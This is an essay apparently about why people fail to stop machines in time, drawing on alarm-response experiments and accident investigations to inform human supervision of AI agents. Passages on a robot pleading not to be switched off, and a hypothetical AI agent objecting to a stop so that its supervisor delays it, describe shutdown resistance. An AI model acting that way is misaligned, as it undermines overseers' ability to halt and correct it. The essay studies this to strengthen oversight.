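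About nine in ten participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If roughly a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The remaining tenth responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

Psychologists call the common pattern probability matching, and it is a poor strategy when true and false alarms look the same. If a system's alarms are right 75 per cent of the time, someone who responds to all of them makes the correct choice 75 per cent of the time, while someone who responds to a random three quarters of them is correct only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because many of the alarms they skip are true.

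Matching is far more expensive when a missed danger costs much more than a needless stop. The monitor in the earlier example produced 1,089 alerts, of which 90 were real. A responder who acted on 8 per cent of alerts, to match the share that were real, would stop about 90 runs, only about 7 of them dangerous. She would save the company roughly $2 billion in needless stops but let through about $41 billion of harm.

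The experiment doesn't show that professionals would go this far. Students hurt nobody by ignoring an alarm, and responding took time away from their main task, so it was reasonable for them to ignore some. Real alerts also differ from one another, and a responder who can tell a likely danger from a routine glitch should answer some and not others. But the result suggests that people adjust to how often an alarm is right and give too little weight to the consequences of ignoring a true one. If so, telling Ines that most alerts are false would make her less likely to stop a run, even when, by the company's own figures, she should stop every run the monitor flags.

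### A room filling with smoke

Other people's behaviour can also make someone less likely to act on a warning. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about city life and had them fill in a questionnaire while they waited. Smoke began to enter through a small wall vent, and the experimenters watched for six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it.

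| Who was in the room | Trials | Trials in which somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

At least one student reported the smoke in 38 per cent of the three-person groups. If each student in a group had acted as students did when alone, the figure would have been 98 per cent (1 − 0.25³). The 38 per cent is imprecise because there were only eight groups, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

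Part of the delay arose because students in groups took longer to notice the smoke. Nearly two thirds of the students who were alone noticed it within five seconds, compared with about a quarter of those in company, perhaps because people in a room with strangers avoid looking around. Once the students in groups had noticed the smoke, they could see that nobody else was alarmed. Those who stayed in the room tended to explain it as something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning, even while they coughed and rubbed their eyes. By the end, the smoke was thick enough to obscure their vision.

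Latané and Darley's explanation is that each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, while the others do the same. People in groups also often leave the job to somebody else, but that fits this experiment less well because the students were in danger themselves. The two problems need different remedies. Naming one person as the responder makes it clear whose job it is, but that person may still open a chat channel, see that nine colleagues have read the alert without comment, and conclude that it is routine.

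The students had no duty to watch for smoke and no training in how to respond to it. An on-call responder has both, so her behaviour may be closer to that of the students who were alone, a quarter of whom still sat in the smoke for six minutes without reporting it. Riders at Davis station who walked past Steven McCluskey may also have taken their cue from one another, although nobody compared them with riders who were alone.

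### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also follow a machine's guidance in an emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it made obvious mistakes on the way. A few minutes later, with the volunteer inside and the door closed, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit up, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could follow its direction or leave through the marked doorway they had entered through.

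All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it fail. The researchers had expected its mistakes to discourage people from following it. In smaller follow-up trials they made the robot perform worse, and in one of these it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Even then, most participants did not take the safe route back to the entrance.

All 26 participants followed the robot, so the true rate under these conditions is probably above 85 per cent. However, the conditions encouraged people to follow it. Its markings identified it as an emergency guide, so people may have assumed that the building's managers had chosen it for that role and that it had information about a danger they couldn't see. The back exit was also real, so nobody in the main experiment had to act against clear evidence to follow the robot. The follow-up trial with the dark room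 is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, but only a handful of people took part.

The volunteers failed to overrule a system that had recently performed badly. A person supervising an AI agent has to be willing to overrule it for that reason. If the agent makes a strange mistake at ten o'clock and at half past ten confidently reports that an alert is a false alarm, the supervisor should give its report less weight. Robinette and colleagues' result suggests that many people won't do this under time pressure.

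### Switching off a robot that objects

A machine can also discourage people from stopping it by appealing to their sympathy. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues tested this in *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot Off?* (2018). Each volunteer planned a week's schedule and answered questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenters then announced over a loudspeaker that the volunteer could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the volunteers, the robot responded with a recorded plea not to switch it off, saying it was scared.

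Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 switched it off but took about twice as long, on average, as people who heard no plea. In the group that heard no plea, everyone who understood the choice switched the robot off.

The researchers also varied the robot's manner. It was chatty and friendly with some people and kept to the task with others. They expected people to hesitate most over the friendly robot, but people hesitated longest when the businesslike robot objected, perhaps because they didn't expect an emotional outburst from it. Surprise may therefore explain some of the delay that looks like sympathy, and surprise should wear off with repetition.

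Thirteen of the 43 volunteers, or 30 per cent, left the robot on. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 45 per cent. It would probably be lower in an emergency, because these volunteers had permission to switch the robot off but no reason to, and leaving it on harmed nobody. Some said afterwards that they had left it on because it asked them to, which is a sensible response to a harmless request.

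An AI agent could present its supervisor with a harder case by reporting, perhaps truthfully, that stopping now would leave a customer's database half changed. Ignoring every such objection would sometimes cause avoidable damage, but investigating each one would let a misbehaving agent reliably delay the stop. The supervisor needs a way to check the claim without relying on the agent, or a way to stop the agent that is safe whether or not the claim is true.

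### Expecting a test, with little to lose

People probably reacted faster in the robot experiments than they would at work. Collins told his participants that the robot was newly installed and prone to malfunctions, and gave each of them 20 practice stops before the 60 that counted. In Helander and colleagues' trials, 10 to 15 per cent of the arm's movements were overruns. If 1 in 1,000 AI runs is dangerous, a supervisor could go for weeks without seeing a dangerous one. Experiments with airline pilots have found that surprise slows trained people too.

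The stakes were small as well. Collins's participants stood behind a plywood barrier, out of the robot's reach, and a simulated patient cannot die. In a real crisis, fear might make people act faster than they did in the laboratory, or it might make them freeze or cling to their first explanation. Latané and Darley's students and Robinette's volunteers had more reason to believe they were in danger, and many still responded badly.

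Pressing the button also had no downside for participants, who didn't lose a night's computing, anger a colleague or have to explain a needless stop to a customer. Only the smoke-filled room experiment combined ambiguous evidence with a choice about whether to raise the alarm, and the students risked no more than a short walk and some embarrassment by reporting the smoke. If embarrassment alone can keep people in a room full of smoke, a $2 million bill could plausibly deter people more from a shutdown, but these experiments don't measure that effect. They also didn't ask people to supervise an AI agent at a computer, where the harmful action may be one line among thousands in a log.

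An experiment that did all this would be difficult to run. Participants would need to be responsible for an agent doing work they valued, and to lose something by stopping it. The harmful action would have to be rare, or participants would learn to expect it. At a realistic rate of 1 run in 1,000, experimenters would need about 50,000 runs to observe 50 responses to a real danger. Raising the rate to 1 in 10 would reduce this to 500 runs, but participants would soon be as alert as the men watching Helander's robot.

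## Accident investigations of operators who could stop and waited

The operators of pipelines, oil rigs and hospital machines have far more at stake than the people in the laboratory, who had little to lose by pressing a button. When operators act too late, official investigators reconstruct what they saw and did. In four accidents between 1988 and 2010, people had some means of limiting the harm but used it late or not at all.

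### The pipeline rupture at Marshall, Michigan

In 2010 the Canadian company Enbridge pumped about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day through Line 6B, a pipeline that crosses Michigan. Its operators worked in a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. On July 25 the pipe split open near Marshall as an operator was finishing a planned shutdown that would keep the line idle for ten hours. The sequence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

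| Time (Michigan) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures, and alarms reach the control room within seconds |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell, but firefighters find no gas leak |
| 4:04 a.m. | Operators restart the line and pump for 59 minutes |
| 7:20 a.m. | They restart it again and pump for 32 minutes |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks about sending someone to look at the pipe; a regional manager sees no need |
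| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phones to say that oil is running into a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | Operators close the valves on either side of the rupture |

The alarms included one from software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it. An analyst whose job was to interpret this software blamed the alarm on column separation, a pocket of vapour in the pipe that can look like a leak. The alarm then cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about it. The operator who took over that evening said nobody had told him about the alarms.

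When he restarted the line the next morning, the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. He told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the pipe had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." By about five o'clock he was pumping 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. He shut the line down when his shift lead told him to.

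The staff then phoned the on-call supervisor, who said they could either treat the alarms as a sign of a leak, or treat them as a sign of column separation and try again. The analyst said the alarm was false, so they tried again. After the second attempt, the operator said it looked like a leak to him and that "something about this feels wrong", but his shift was ending.

An operator on the next shift found the sudden pressure drop in the previous evening's records. The regional manager was still unconvinced that there was a leak, partly because nobody had called to report one, and he agreed to a third restart. Residents had been calling the emergency number about the smell since the night before, but nobody had passed their calls on to Enbridge.

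The pipe released an estimated 843,444 gallons, and the operators pumped 81 per cent of that into it during the two restarts, which lasted about an hour and a half in total. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012. The operators spent the 17 hours trying to work out what was wrong, and the valves took a minute to close once somebody had seen the oil.

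### How the ten-minute rule failed

Enbridge already required its operators to shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain an abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. It adopted the rule after another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 1991 and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Operators in the same control room had blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and had kept pumping for more than an hour. At the rate the operator reported in 2010, ten minutes of pumping would have added about 66,000 gallons to that year's spill, a tenth of what the two restarts added.

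The rule depended on the staff agreeing that the ten minutes had started. When the operator reported that the time was up and that there was almost no pressure beyond Marshall, the shift lead and the analyst told him to continue. Another shift lead was using a draft procedure that Enbridge had circulated for comment but not approved. Under the draft, the ten minutes began only after the pipe's expected refill time, which he estimated at 20 minutes. The draft required him to make this estimate before the restart, and if he had, even the draft would have allowed only about half an hour. One operator told the investigators that the staff had become used to exceeding the limit. Any time limit, including OpenAI's 30-minute rule, can fail in the same way if the people under pressure to continue also decide when it starts.

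The approved procedure also required field staff to check for a leak after a shutdown, and it allowed a restart only if they found none and a supervisor agreed. The control room got the supervisor's agreement without the check. Another procedure required staff to assume a leak if the oil received fell more than 10 per cent short of the oil pumped in, and the shortfall that morning was several times that.

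The line was already off before the second restart, so the staff were deciding whether to leave it off while somebody went to look. Suppose half a day's delay would have cost $5 million, and pumping into a broken pipe would have added $400 million to the damage. The stop threshold would then have been a 1.25 per cent chance of a leak. Those figures are invented, but an operator who saw a leak as one of two likely explanations put the chance far above any plausible threshold.

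The NTSB found that operators also had the authority to halt the flow without fear of punishment. In practice they deferred to the analyst, who understood the software better. The analyst's instructions were to tell the shift lead that the software was unreliable during column separation and that the decision to start the line belonged to the operator. But the operators expected him to say whether an alarm was "valid" or "false", and when he said "false" they considered the matter settled. The analyst and the operators could each believe that the other had ruled out a leak.

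Experience made the analyst's explanation easy to accept. Analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms in an average 12-hour shift, and one said that three in five turned out to be column separation. But those figures covered all of Enbridge's lines. On Line 6B, the company had attributed only three alarms to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the flat land makes it unlikely. Ines would make the same mistake if she judged an alert about five agents sharing a stolen password by her experience with alerts in general.

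The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train operators, analysts and supervisors together twice a year, and improve leak detection during pipeline startups and shutdowns. It also asked the federal pipeline regulator to extend its competence tests to everyone involved in operating decisions. Operators had to requalify every three years, but the analysts and supervisors who advised them did not. The operators had practised on a simulator that didn't reproduce the leak software's alarms.

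### The emergency disconnect on Deepwater Horizon

Three months earlier, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Transocean owned the rig and was drilling a well for BP. The rig had an emergency disconnect system, which would cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig so it could move away. Somebody had to start it by hand, from a panel on the drill floor or another on the bridge.

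The crew had signs of trouble hours before the explosion. According to the investigation report published by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, they noticed unexpected pressure in the drill pipe shortly before six in the evening. They tried three times to release it, and eventually attributed it to a "bladder effect". At about 9:42 they detected fluid flowing up the well and sent it to a device that separates gas from drilling mud. They then closed some of the valves on the blowout preventer, the safety equipment at the top of the well, but gas had already passed it. The first explosion came at about 9:50.

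The drill crew therefore knew for about eight minutes that the well was flowing, and they spent that time trying smaller measures. BSEE found no evidence that anybody on the drill floor tried to disconnect. People who might have known died in the explosions, so this doesn't prove that nobody tried.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) recounts, from testimony, an argument on the bridge about disconnecting, which began after the explosions. The supervisor responsible for the subsea equipment told the captain that he was disconnecting. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. BP's representative, who was standing by the panel, first said that the crew had closed the well, then told the supervisor to press the button, and he did. About five minutes later, the manager in charge of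 drilling reached the bridge, and the captain asked him for permission to disconnect. The supervisor replied that he had already done it.

The captain asked because the rig had two commanders. The drilling manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain when it was travelling or in an emergency. The rig's manual described how to hand over command, with a public announcement if possible, but nobody made one. The Coast Guard found that the captain did not know he had the authority to disconnect. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) reports that a senior Transocean official testified that crew members had been waiting for orders to disconnect.

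The confusion on the bridge probably made little difference to the outcome. The panel lit up as if it were working, but there was no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) reported that an automatic system, probably triggered by the explosion, also failed to seal the well. If disconnecting could have saved the rig, the drill crew would have had to do it before the gas ignited.

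A bridge officer also had a control that would have shut down the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas. She received a series of gas alarms but left the engines running, because she had no training or instructions to shut them down. A shutdown would have cut the power that held the rig in position, and a drifting rig could have damaged its connection to the well. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions near the engines. But BSEE put the first explosion only 30 to 60 seconds after the first gas alarm, which left an untrained officer very little time to weigh one danger against the other.

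The Coast Guard recommended rules that would name one person in charge in both normal and emergency conditions. It also wanted the international code for drilling rigs to specify which shutdowns should follow a gas alarm and which should be automatic. BSEE was less concerned with the captain's authority, because the drilling crew would usually be better able to judge when to disconnect.

### The platforms connected to Piper Alpha

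On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 men. Gas pipelines connected it to other platforms, including Tartan and Claymore. A survivor recalls in Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* that those pipelines burst in the heat, causing further explosions and feeding the fire.

Staff on Tartan and Claymore could have stopped their own production, but both platforms kept producing after the first explosion. The usual explanation is that their managers were reluctant to shut down without approval from their superiors. Unlike the crew of Deepwater Horizon, they faced an emergency on another platform, while the cost of stopping would fall on their own.

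It is less clear how many lives an earlier stop would have saved. The Society of Petroleum Engineers article *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large quantity of gas and oil in three high-pressure pipelines. Halting production prevents more from entering a pipeline but doesn't empty it. The managers could have stopped making the fire worse, but the gas and oil already in the pipelines would still have endangered the men on Piper Alpha.

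Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that he criticized Occidental, the platform's operator, for assuming that its work permit system was functioning because nobody had reported a problem. Enbridge's regional manager made a similar assumption when nobody phoned. Occidental had also kept the platform's diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving work, so they could not start automatically, despite a recommendation to change this.

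### A radiation source left inside a patient

The fourth accident happened at a cancer clinic in the town of Indiana, Pennsylvania. On November 16, 1992, staff treated an 82-year-old woman with a machine that briefly places a tiny piece of radioactive iridium inside the body, then withdraws it. The iridium stayed inside her, and the staff sent her back to her nursing home. She died five days later. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 92-03* (1992), a doctor advising the commission provisionally concluded that the radiation had killed her or contributed heavily to her death. The iridium also exposed other residents and the nursing home's staff to radiation until someone removed it after she died.

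According to the usual account, a radiation monitor at the clinic had gone off, but the staff assumed it was faulty. Nobody realized the iridium was missing until November 27, when it set off another monitor at the entrance to a waste site in Ohio, as NRC announced at the time. The clinic told the regulator on December 1, according to NRC's *Loss of an Iridium-192 Source and Therapy Misadministration* (1993).

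Unlike Enbridge's staff, the clinic's staff had no expensive decision to make. They could have checked the patient with a hand-held radiation meter in less than a minute before she left, and a source strong enough to set off the alarm at a waste site would have been obvious. The regulator's bulletin dealt with the release of patients after this kind of treatment. Routinely measuring every patient is a good safeguard because it doesn't require anyone to believe the alarm.

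### Innocent explanations, costs and authority

People accepted an innocent explanation in at least three of the four accidents. The explanations were plausible, since pipelines do develop pockets of vapour and monitors do break. They became dangerous when people used them to account for whatever happened next. At Enbridge, the analyst said the missing oil was filling the gap in the pipe, so a growing shortfall seemed as consistent with his theory as with a leak. It helps to decide in advance how much missing oil would disprove such an explanation. Enbridge had done so by setting a 10 per cent limit, but nobody applied it.

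False alarms also led people to weaken their own warnings. Transocean's crew set some of Deepwater Horizon's gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. They had also bypassed an automatic shutdown on the drilling controls because it kept cutting the power unnecessarily, and a colleague told the chief electrician that the shutdown had been off for five years. Both changes made the rig easier to live and work on, but they also made the response to a real leak slower.

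There is less evidence that people waited to avoid the consequences of stopping. Enbridge's staff wanted to resume deliveries, but in the calls that the NTSB describes they argue about what the alarms mean, and nobody objects to the cost of a delay. Shutting down Deepwater Horizon's engines carried a real physical risk, but the bridge officer said she didn't know of any procedure that required it, and that is a simpler explanation for the wait. The consequences may still have mattered, because people are readier to believe an innocent explanation when it lets them carry on working, but we can't distinguish that motive from an honest mistake using these investigations.

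Deepwater Horizon's captain didn't know he had the authority to act, while Enbridge's operator knew he had it but deferred to a colleague with more expertise. The NTSB had seen similar deference before, including in a 1990 collision at Detroit's airport, where a captain newly back from a long absence let his first officer direct the plane on the ground, and they ended up on an active runway. Telling Ines that she may stop any run would solve the captain's problem but not the operator's. She would also need to know that she must still decide for herself when an engineer reassures her.

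### Why the accidents cannot show how often people wait

Investigators write reports about operators who waited, but seldom about those who stopped in time. Suppose 1,000 operators receive a true warning and 990 act on it. Investigators then write ten reports about people who explained away an alarm. If only 500 acted, there would be more reports, but each would read much the same. Readers can't work out from these reports what share of operators wait unless someone also counts those who stopped in time.

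The same gap makes it hard to identify causes. Unclear authority could appear in eight failures out of ten and still have made no difference, if it is just as common in workplaces where people stopped in time. The sequence of events at Enbridge is good evidence that deferring to an analyst can delay a shutdown, but it is not evidence that removing such analysts would make shutdowns faster on average, since analysts also prevent needless stops.

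Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the right answer look more obvious than it was. Canada's National Energy Board wrote that Enbridge "repeatedly misinterpreted a series of alarms". At the rates the NTSB gives, Enbridge's analysts answered about 1,200 to 3,100 calls about leak alarms a year, and very few can have involved a rupture. On the first evening, the line was shutting down and the alarm cleared by itself, so column separation was an understandable diagnosis, though wrong. It was much harder to defend by five the next morning, because most of the oil had not arrived.

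One way to allow for hindsight is to look for people who reached the right conclusion before they knew the outcome. Enbridge's telephone recordings include several. The night operator twice raised the possibility of a leak, and the third shift's lead asked about sending someone to look at the pipe. The NTSB concluded that none of the team recognised the rupture. Nobody was sure of it, but the recordings show that some people suspected it and that more senior people argued against the idea. The evidence from Deepwater Horizon is weaker, because witnesses described the argument on the bridge weeks or months later, when they knew that 11 people had died and that they might be blamed. Accounts of the Indiana case were disputed too. Oncology Services Corporation (1993), which owned the clinic, responded formally to the regulator's report through a law firm.

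Investigators learned of a rare success because they were already nearby. About three weeks after the accident in Indiana, the same model of machine failed at a Pittsburgh clinic run by the same company. This time the staff acted quickly and appear to have prevented an injury, according to NRC (1992). They put the iridium in a lead container, and a physicist checked the room. The patient received an estimated 0.5 to 1 rem, about as much as from many routine diagnostic procedures.

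The two clinics had the same owner and equipment, so neither ownership nor equipment can fully explain why one patient died and the other was unharmed. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Pittsburgh staff may have heard about the Indiana death, which investigators had been looking into for several days. That would have given them a reason to believe their machine could fail, which the first clinic's staff never had.

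## Accident investigations of people who tried to stop and failed

Enbridge's operators doubted that the pipe was leaking, and Deepwater Horizon's captain didn't know he could order the disconnection. In other accidents, people knew they were in trouble and tried to stop it straight away, but failed because they used the wrong control, didn't know how the right one worked, or misjudged what it would do.

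### Drivers who press the accelerator to stop

By the late 1980s, thousands of drivers had complained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, that their cars had suddenly accelerated at full power, typically as they shifted out of Park, and that the brakes had failed. Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, studied ten models for the agency and found physical evidence of brake failure in only a handful of the reported cases. They concluded that when a car had no detectable fault, the driver had most probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

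Schmidt (1989), in *Unintended acceleration*, explains how a driver who intends to brake can press the accelerator instead. Slight variations in the nerves and muscles occasionally send the foot to the wrong place. The driver then thinks the brake is failing and presses harder, which makes the car go faster. Schmidt reports that the acceleration can last as long as 12 seconds, which should be enough time to turn a key. But in *Braking Bad*, which Almendron reposted, he writes that drivers typically do not switch off the ignition, shift to neutral or apply the parking brake.

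In *The Farmers' Market*, Lee gives two reasons why drivers who press the accelerator by mistake fail to stop the car. They believe their foot is on the brake, and they panic so badly that they stop reasoning. The mistaken belief explains why they keep pressing the pedal, but a driver who thinks the brakes have failed has more reason to switch off the engine. Panic must therefore explain why they don't switch it off, and there is less evidence for panic. Lee recounts a police officer's testimony about an elderly woman whose car had ended up on top of another. When the officer climbed in to switch off the racing engine, she was staring straight ahead with her foot still pressing the accelerator to the floor.

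People can hit the wrong pedal without panicking. Schmidt and Young (2010), in *Cars gone wild*, searched more than a million North Carolina accident reports and found 3,740 crashes in which a driver's foot slipped off the brake or hit the accelerator by mistake. They classified 84 per cent of these drivers as neither hurried nor distracted. That share may be too high, because police officers don't always record that a driver was in a hurry.

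Most of those drivers knew what they had done. But a separate search found 39 crashes in which the car had shot off just after leaving Park, and none of those drivers blamed themselves. They had used the control wrongly and couldn't correct the mistake because they hadn't noticed it. Ines could have the same trouble if she meant to click "cancel" but clicked "pause". When the stolen password kept working, she might conclude that the control was broken and click the same button again.

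### The start button in Mark Saylor's Lexus

Drivers who report a runaway car are sometimes right. On August 28, 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving his wife, daughter and brother-in-law near San Diego in a Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him. About a minute before the crash, his brother-in-law phoned the police to say that the accelerator was stuck and the brakes weren't working. The car hit another vehicle at 120 miles an hour, according to *Toyota Dealers Will Inspect Floormats Following Fatal Accident* (2009). All four people in the Lexus died.

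Toyota cited preliminary police findings suggesting that a floor mat from a different Lexus model had jammed the accelerator. Saylor seems to have used the brake. Just Auto reported signs that heavy braking against the engine at full power had worn down the brake surfaces. To stop the car, he would have had to switch off the engine or disengage it from the wheels.

The car had a start button instead of a key, and while the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for three seconds to stop the engine. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* calculates that at 120 miles an hour, the car would have travelled 528 feet in that time. The designers presumably wanted to keep drivers from stopping the engine by accident, but a frightened driver is likely to jab at a button instead of holding it.

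The dashboard did not explain the three-second hold, according to IEEE Spectrum's *More On Runaway Luxury Cars*. The owner's manual did, but people seldom read the manual of a borrowed car. Everyone in the car died, so we can't be sure Saylor tried the button. Two years earlier, NHTSA had found that some other Lexus drivers pressed the button and failed to stop the engine, apparently because they didn't know they had to hold it.

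Shifting to neutral isn't always easy either. CNNMoney's *Hit the brakes! Drivers hit the gas instead* (2011) reports NASA's finding that complicated gear selectors can confuse a panicking driver, who may knock the lever sideways into the manual-shift area and then struggle to reach neutral.

Many drivers do regain control. When NHTSA surveyed owners of the 2007 model, 59 of the 600 who replied said they had experienced unintended acceleration. The survey doesn't give a success rate, because owners who had a frightening experience were probably more likely to reply, and drivers who died could not reply.

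Saylor's crash also complicated the argument about whom to blame. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said in KPBS's *Runaway Cars* (2010) that the 1989 study had led people to dismiss later complaints as driver error. But Schmidt and Young suggested that pedal errors might explain essentially all of the new complaints. The worn brakes and the floor mat make Saylor's case a strong exception. If an operator says a stop control isn't working, a colleague should consider that either the operator or the control could be at fault, and try another way of stopping the machine.

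### The wrong pair of buttons at Davis-Besse

At 1:35 a.m. on June 9, 1985, a water pump failed at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and half a minute later the safety systems shut down the reactor. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the plant relied on water in two steam generators to carry that heat away. The generators soon lost the rest of their normal water supply, so the operators had to start the emergency supply to complete the shutdown that the safety systems had begun. NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes what went wrong.

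About six minutes after the first pump failed, an operator went to a panel behind the main console. It had two columns of five buttons, roughly at knee height. He meant to press the fourth pair, for low water level, but pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure. That signalled a broken steam pipe at both steam generators, so the system cut off the emergency water to both, as it was designed to do.

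The controls were labelled with plant faults, so the operator had to work out which fault would make the system start the emergency water supply. He knew what he wanted to do but failed to find the right control among several that looked alike. The NRC's investigators pointed out that the panel could have had a single button labelled to start it.

The operator didn't need to press anything, because the automatic system called for water to one steam generator four seconds before he pressed the buttons and to the second one five seconds after. His mistaken signal overrode both automatic signals. The plant had trained him to start safety systems by hand when he expected them to start automatically. The NRC considered this practice normally sound, but it gives people an extra chance to make a mistake.

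The shift supervisor corrected the error in about a minute, which would have been fast enough if the equipment had worked. But two valves wouldn't reopen, and both emergency pumps had shut down automatically. Workers ran to locked rooms deep in the plant to fix them by hand. The steam generators received no water for about 12 minutes and had nearly boiled dry by the time the workers succeeded. The plant suffered no major damage and released no abnormal amount of radioactivity.

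Meanwhile, the supervisor put off a last-resort cooling method that would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and closed the plant for days. He called it "a pretty drastic step". The NRC concluded that he was influenced by the clean-up and long closure, and by his belief that the water was about to return. This is clearer evidence than anything in the Enbridge recordings that people hesitate because of the consequences of acting. The procedure required the step once both steam generators were dry, but that was hard to tell. One sign was a water level below 8 inches on a gauge marked from 0 to 250, and the display that would have shown the trend was out of order.

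### The cutout switches on the Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS. When the nose rose too high, MCAS was supposed to push it down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could reverse each movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would start again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares three flights with the fault.

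| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, on the flight before the crash | Used the cutout switches, turned the motor back on, then cut it out again when the problem returned | Landed safely, adjusting the stabilizer by hand |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements with the control-wheel switches, but not the last few fully | Crashed, killing 189 people |
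| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Used the cutout switches, then apparently turned the motor back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The crew of Lion Air 610 stopped MCAS for almost two minutes, probably without knowing it. The software worked only with the flaps (panels that extend from the wings at low speed) fully retracted, and the crew had extended them. When they retracted the flaps, the nose-down movements resumed. The crew countered each one for another six minutes but never used the control that would have ended them all.

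The Ethiopian crew found the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The switches disconnected the motor from both MCAS and the pilots, so the pilots could no longer use it to correct the balance. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. They probably wanted its help, though the flight data isn't enough to confirm their reasons. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The switches had stopped MCAS without reversing its earlier adjustments, and had removed the easiest way to reverse them. Someone who stops an AI agent by closing its account could face the same difficulty if they need that account to reverse the agent's changes.

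Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, take "immediate action" to correct it and follow the procedure they had memorised. It therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This rating helped determine how much protection the design needed.

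Boeing tested its assumptions by moving the stabilizer while pilots flew a simulator. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also shook the captain's control column and produced conflicting speed and height readings. The tests therefore did not show how pilots would respond if they had to pick out the stabilizer problem from several apparent emergencies, as the real crews had to. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect the pilots' response.

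The Ethiopian captain began to counter the first movement about 12 seconds after it started and three seconds after it stopped, which was not especially slow. But he reversed only part of it, and MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. He could have reacted much faster and still not chosen the control that would have ended the problem, because reaction time measures only how soon a person acts. The NTSB criticised the design assumptions, and its chairman stressed in a statement that it had not analysed the pilots' actions.

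### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. For about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Of these accidents, this one is the most similar to an accident involving AI agents, because the software acted on the outside world faster than people could follow. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, a US financial regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

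In the days before, a technician had copied new code onto seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market but had missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once turned it on. When orders with that setting arrived, the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer registered when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

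Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that could have warned them of the problem. The emails contained the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell what was causing the build-up because their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy, and the account mixed trades from several sources.

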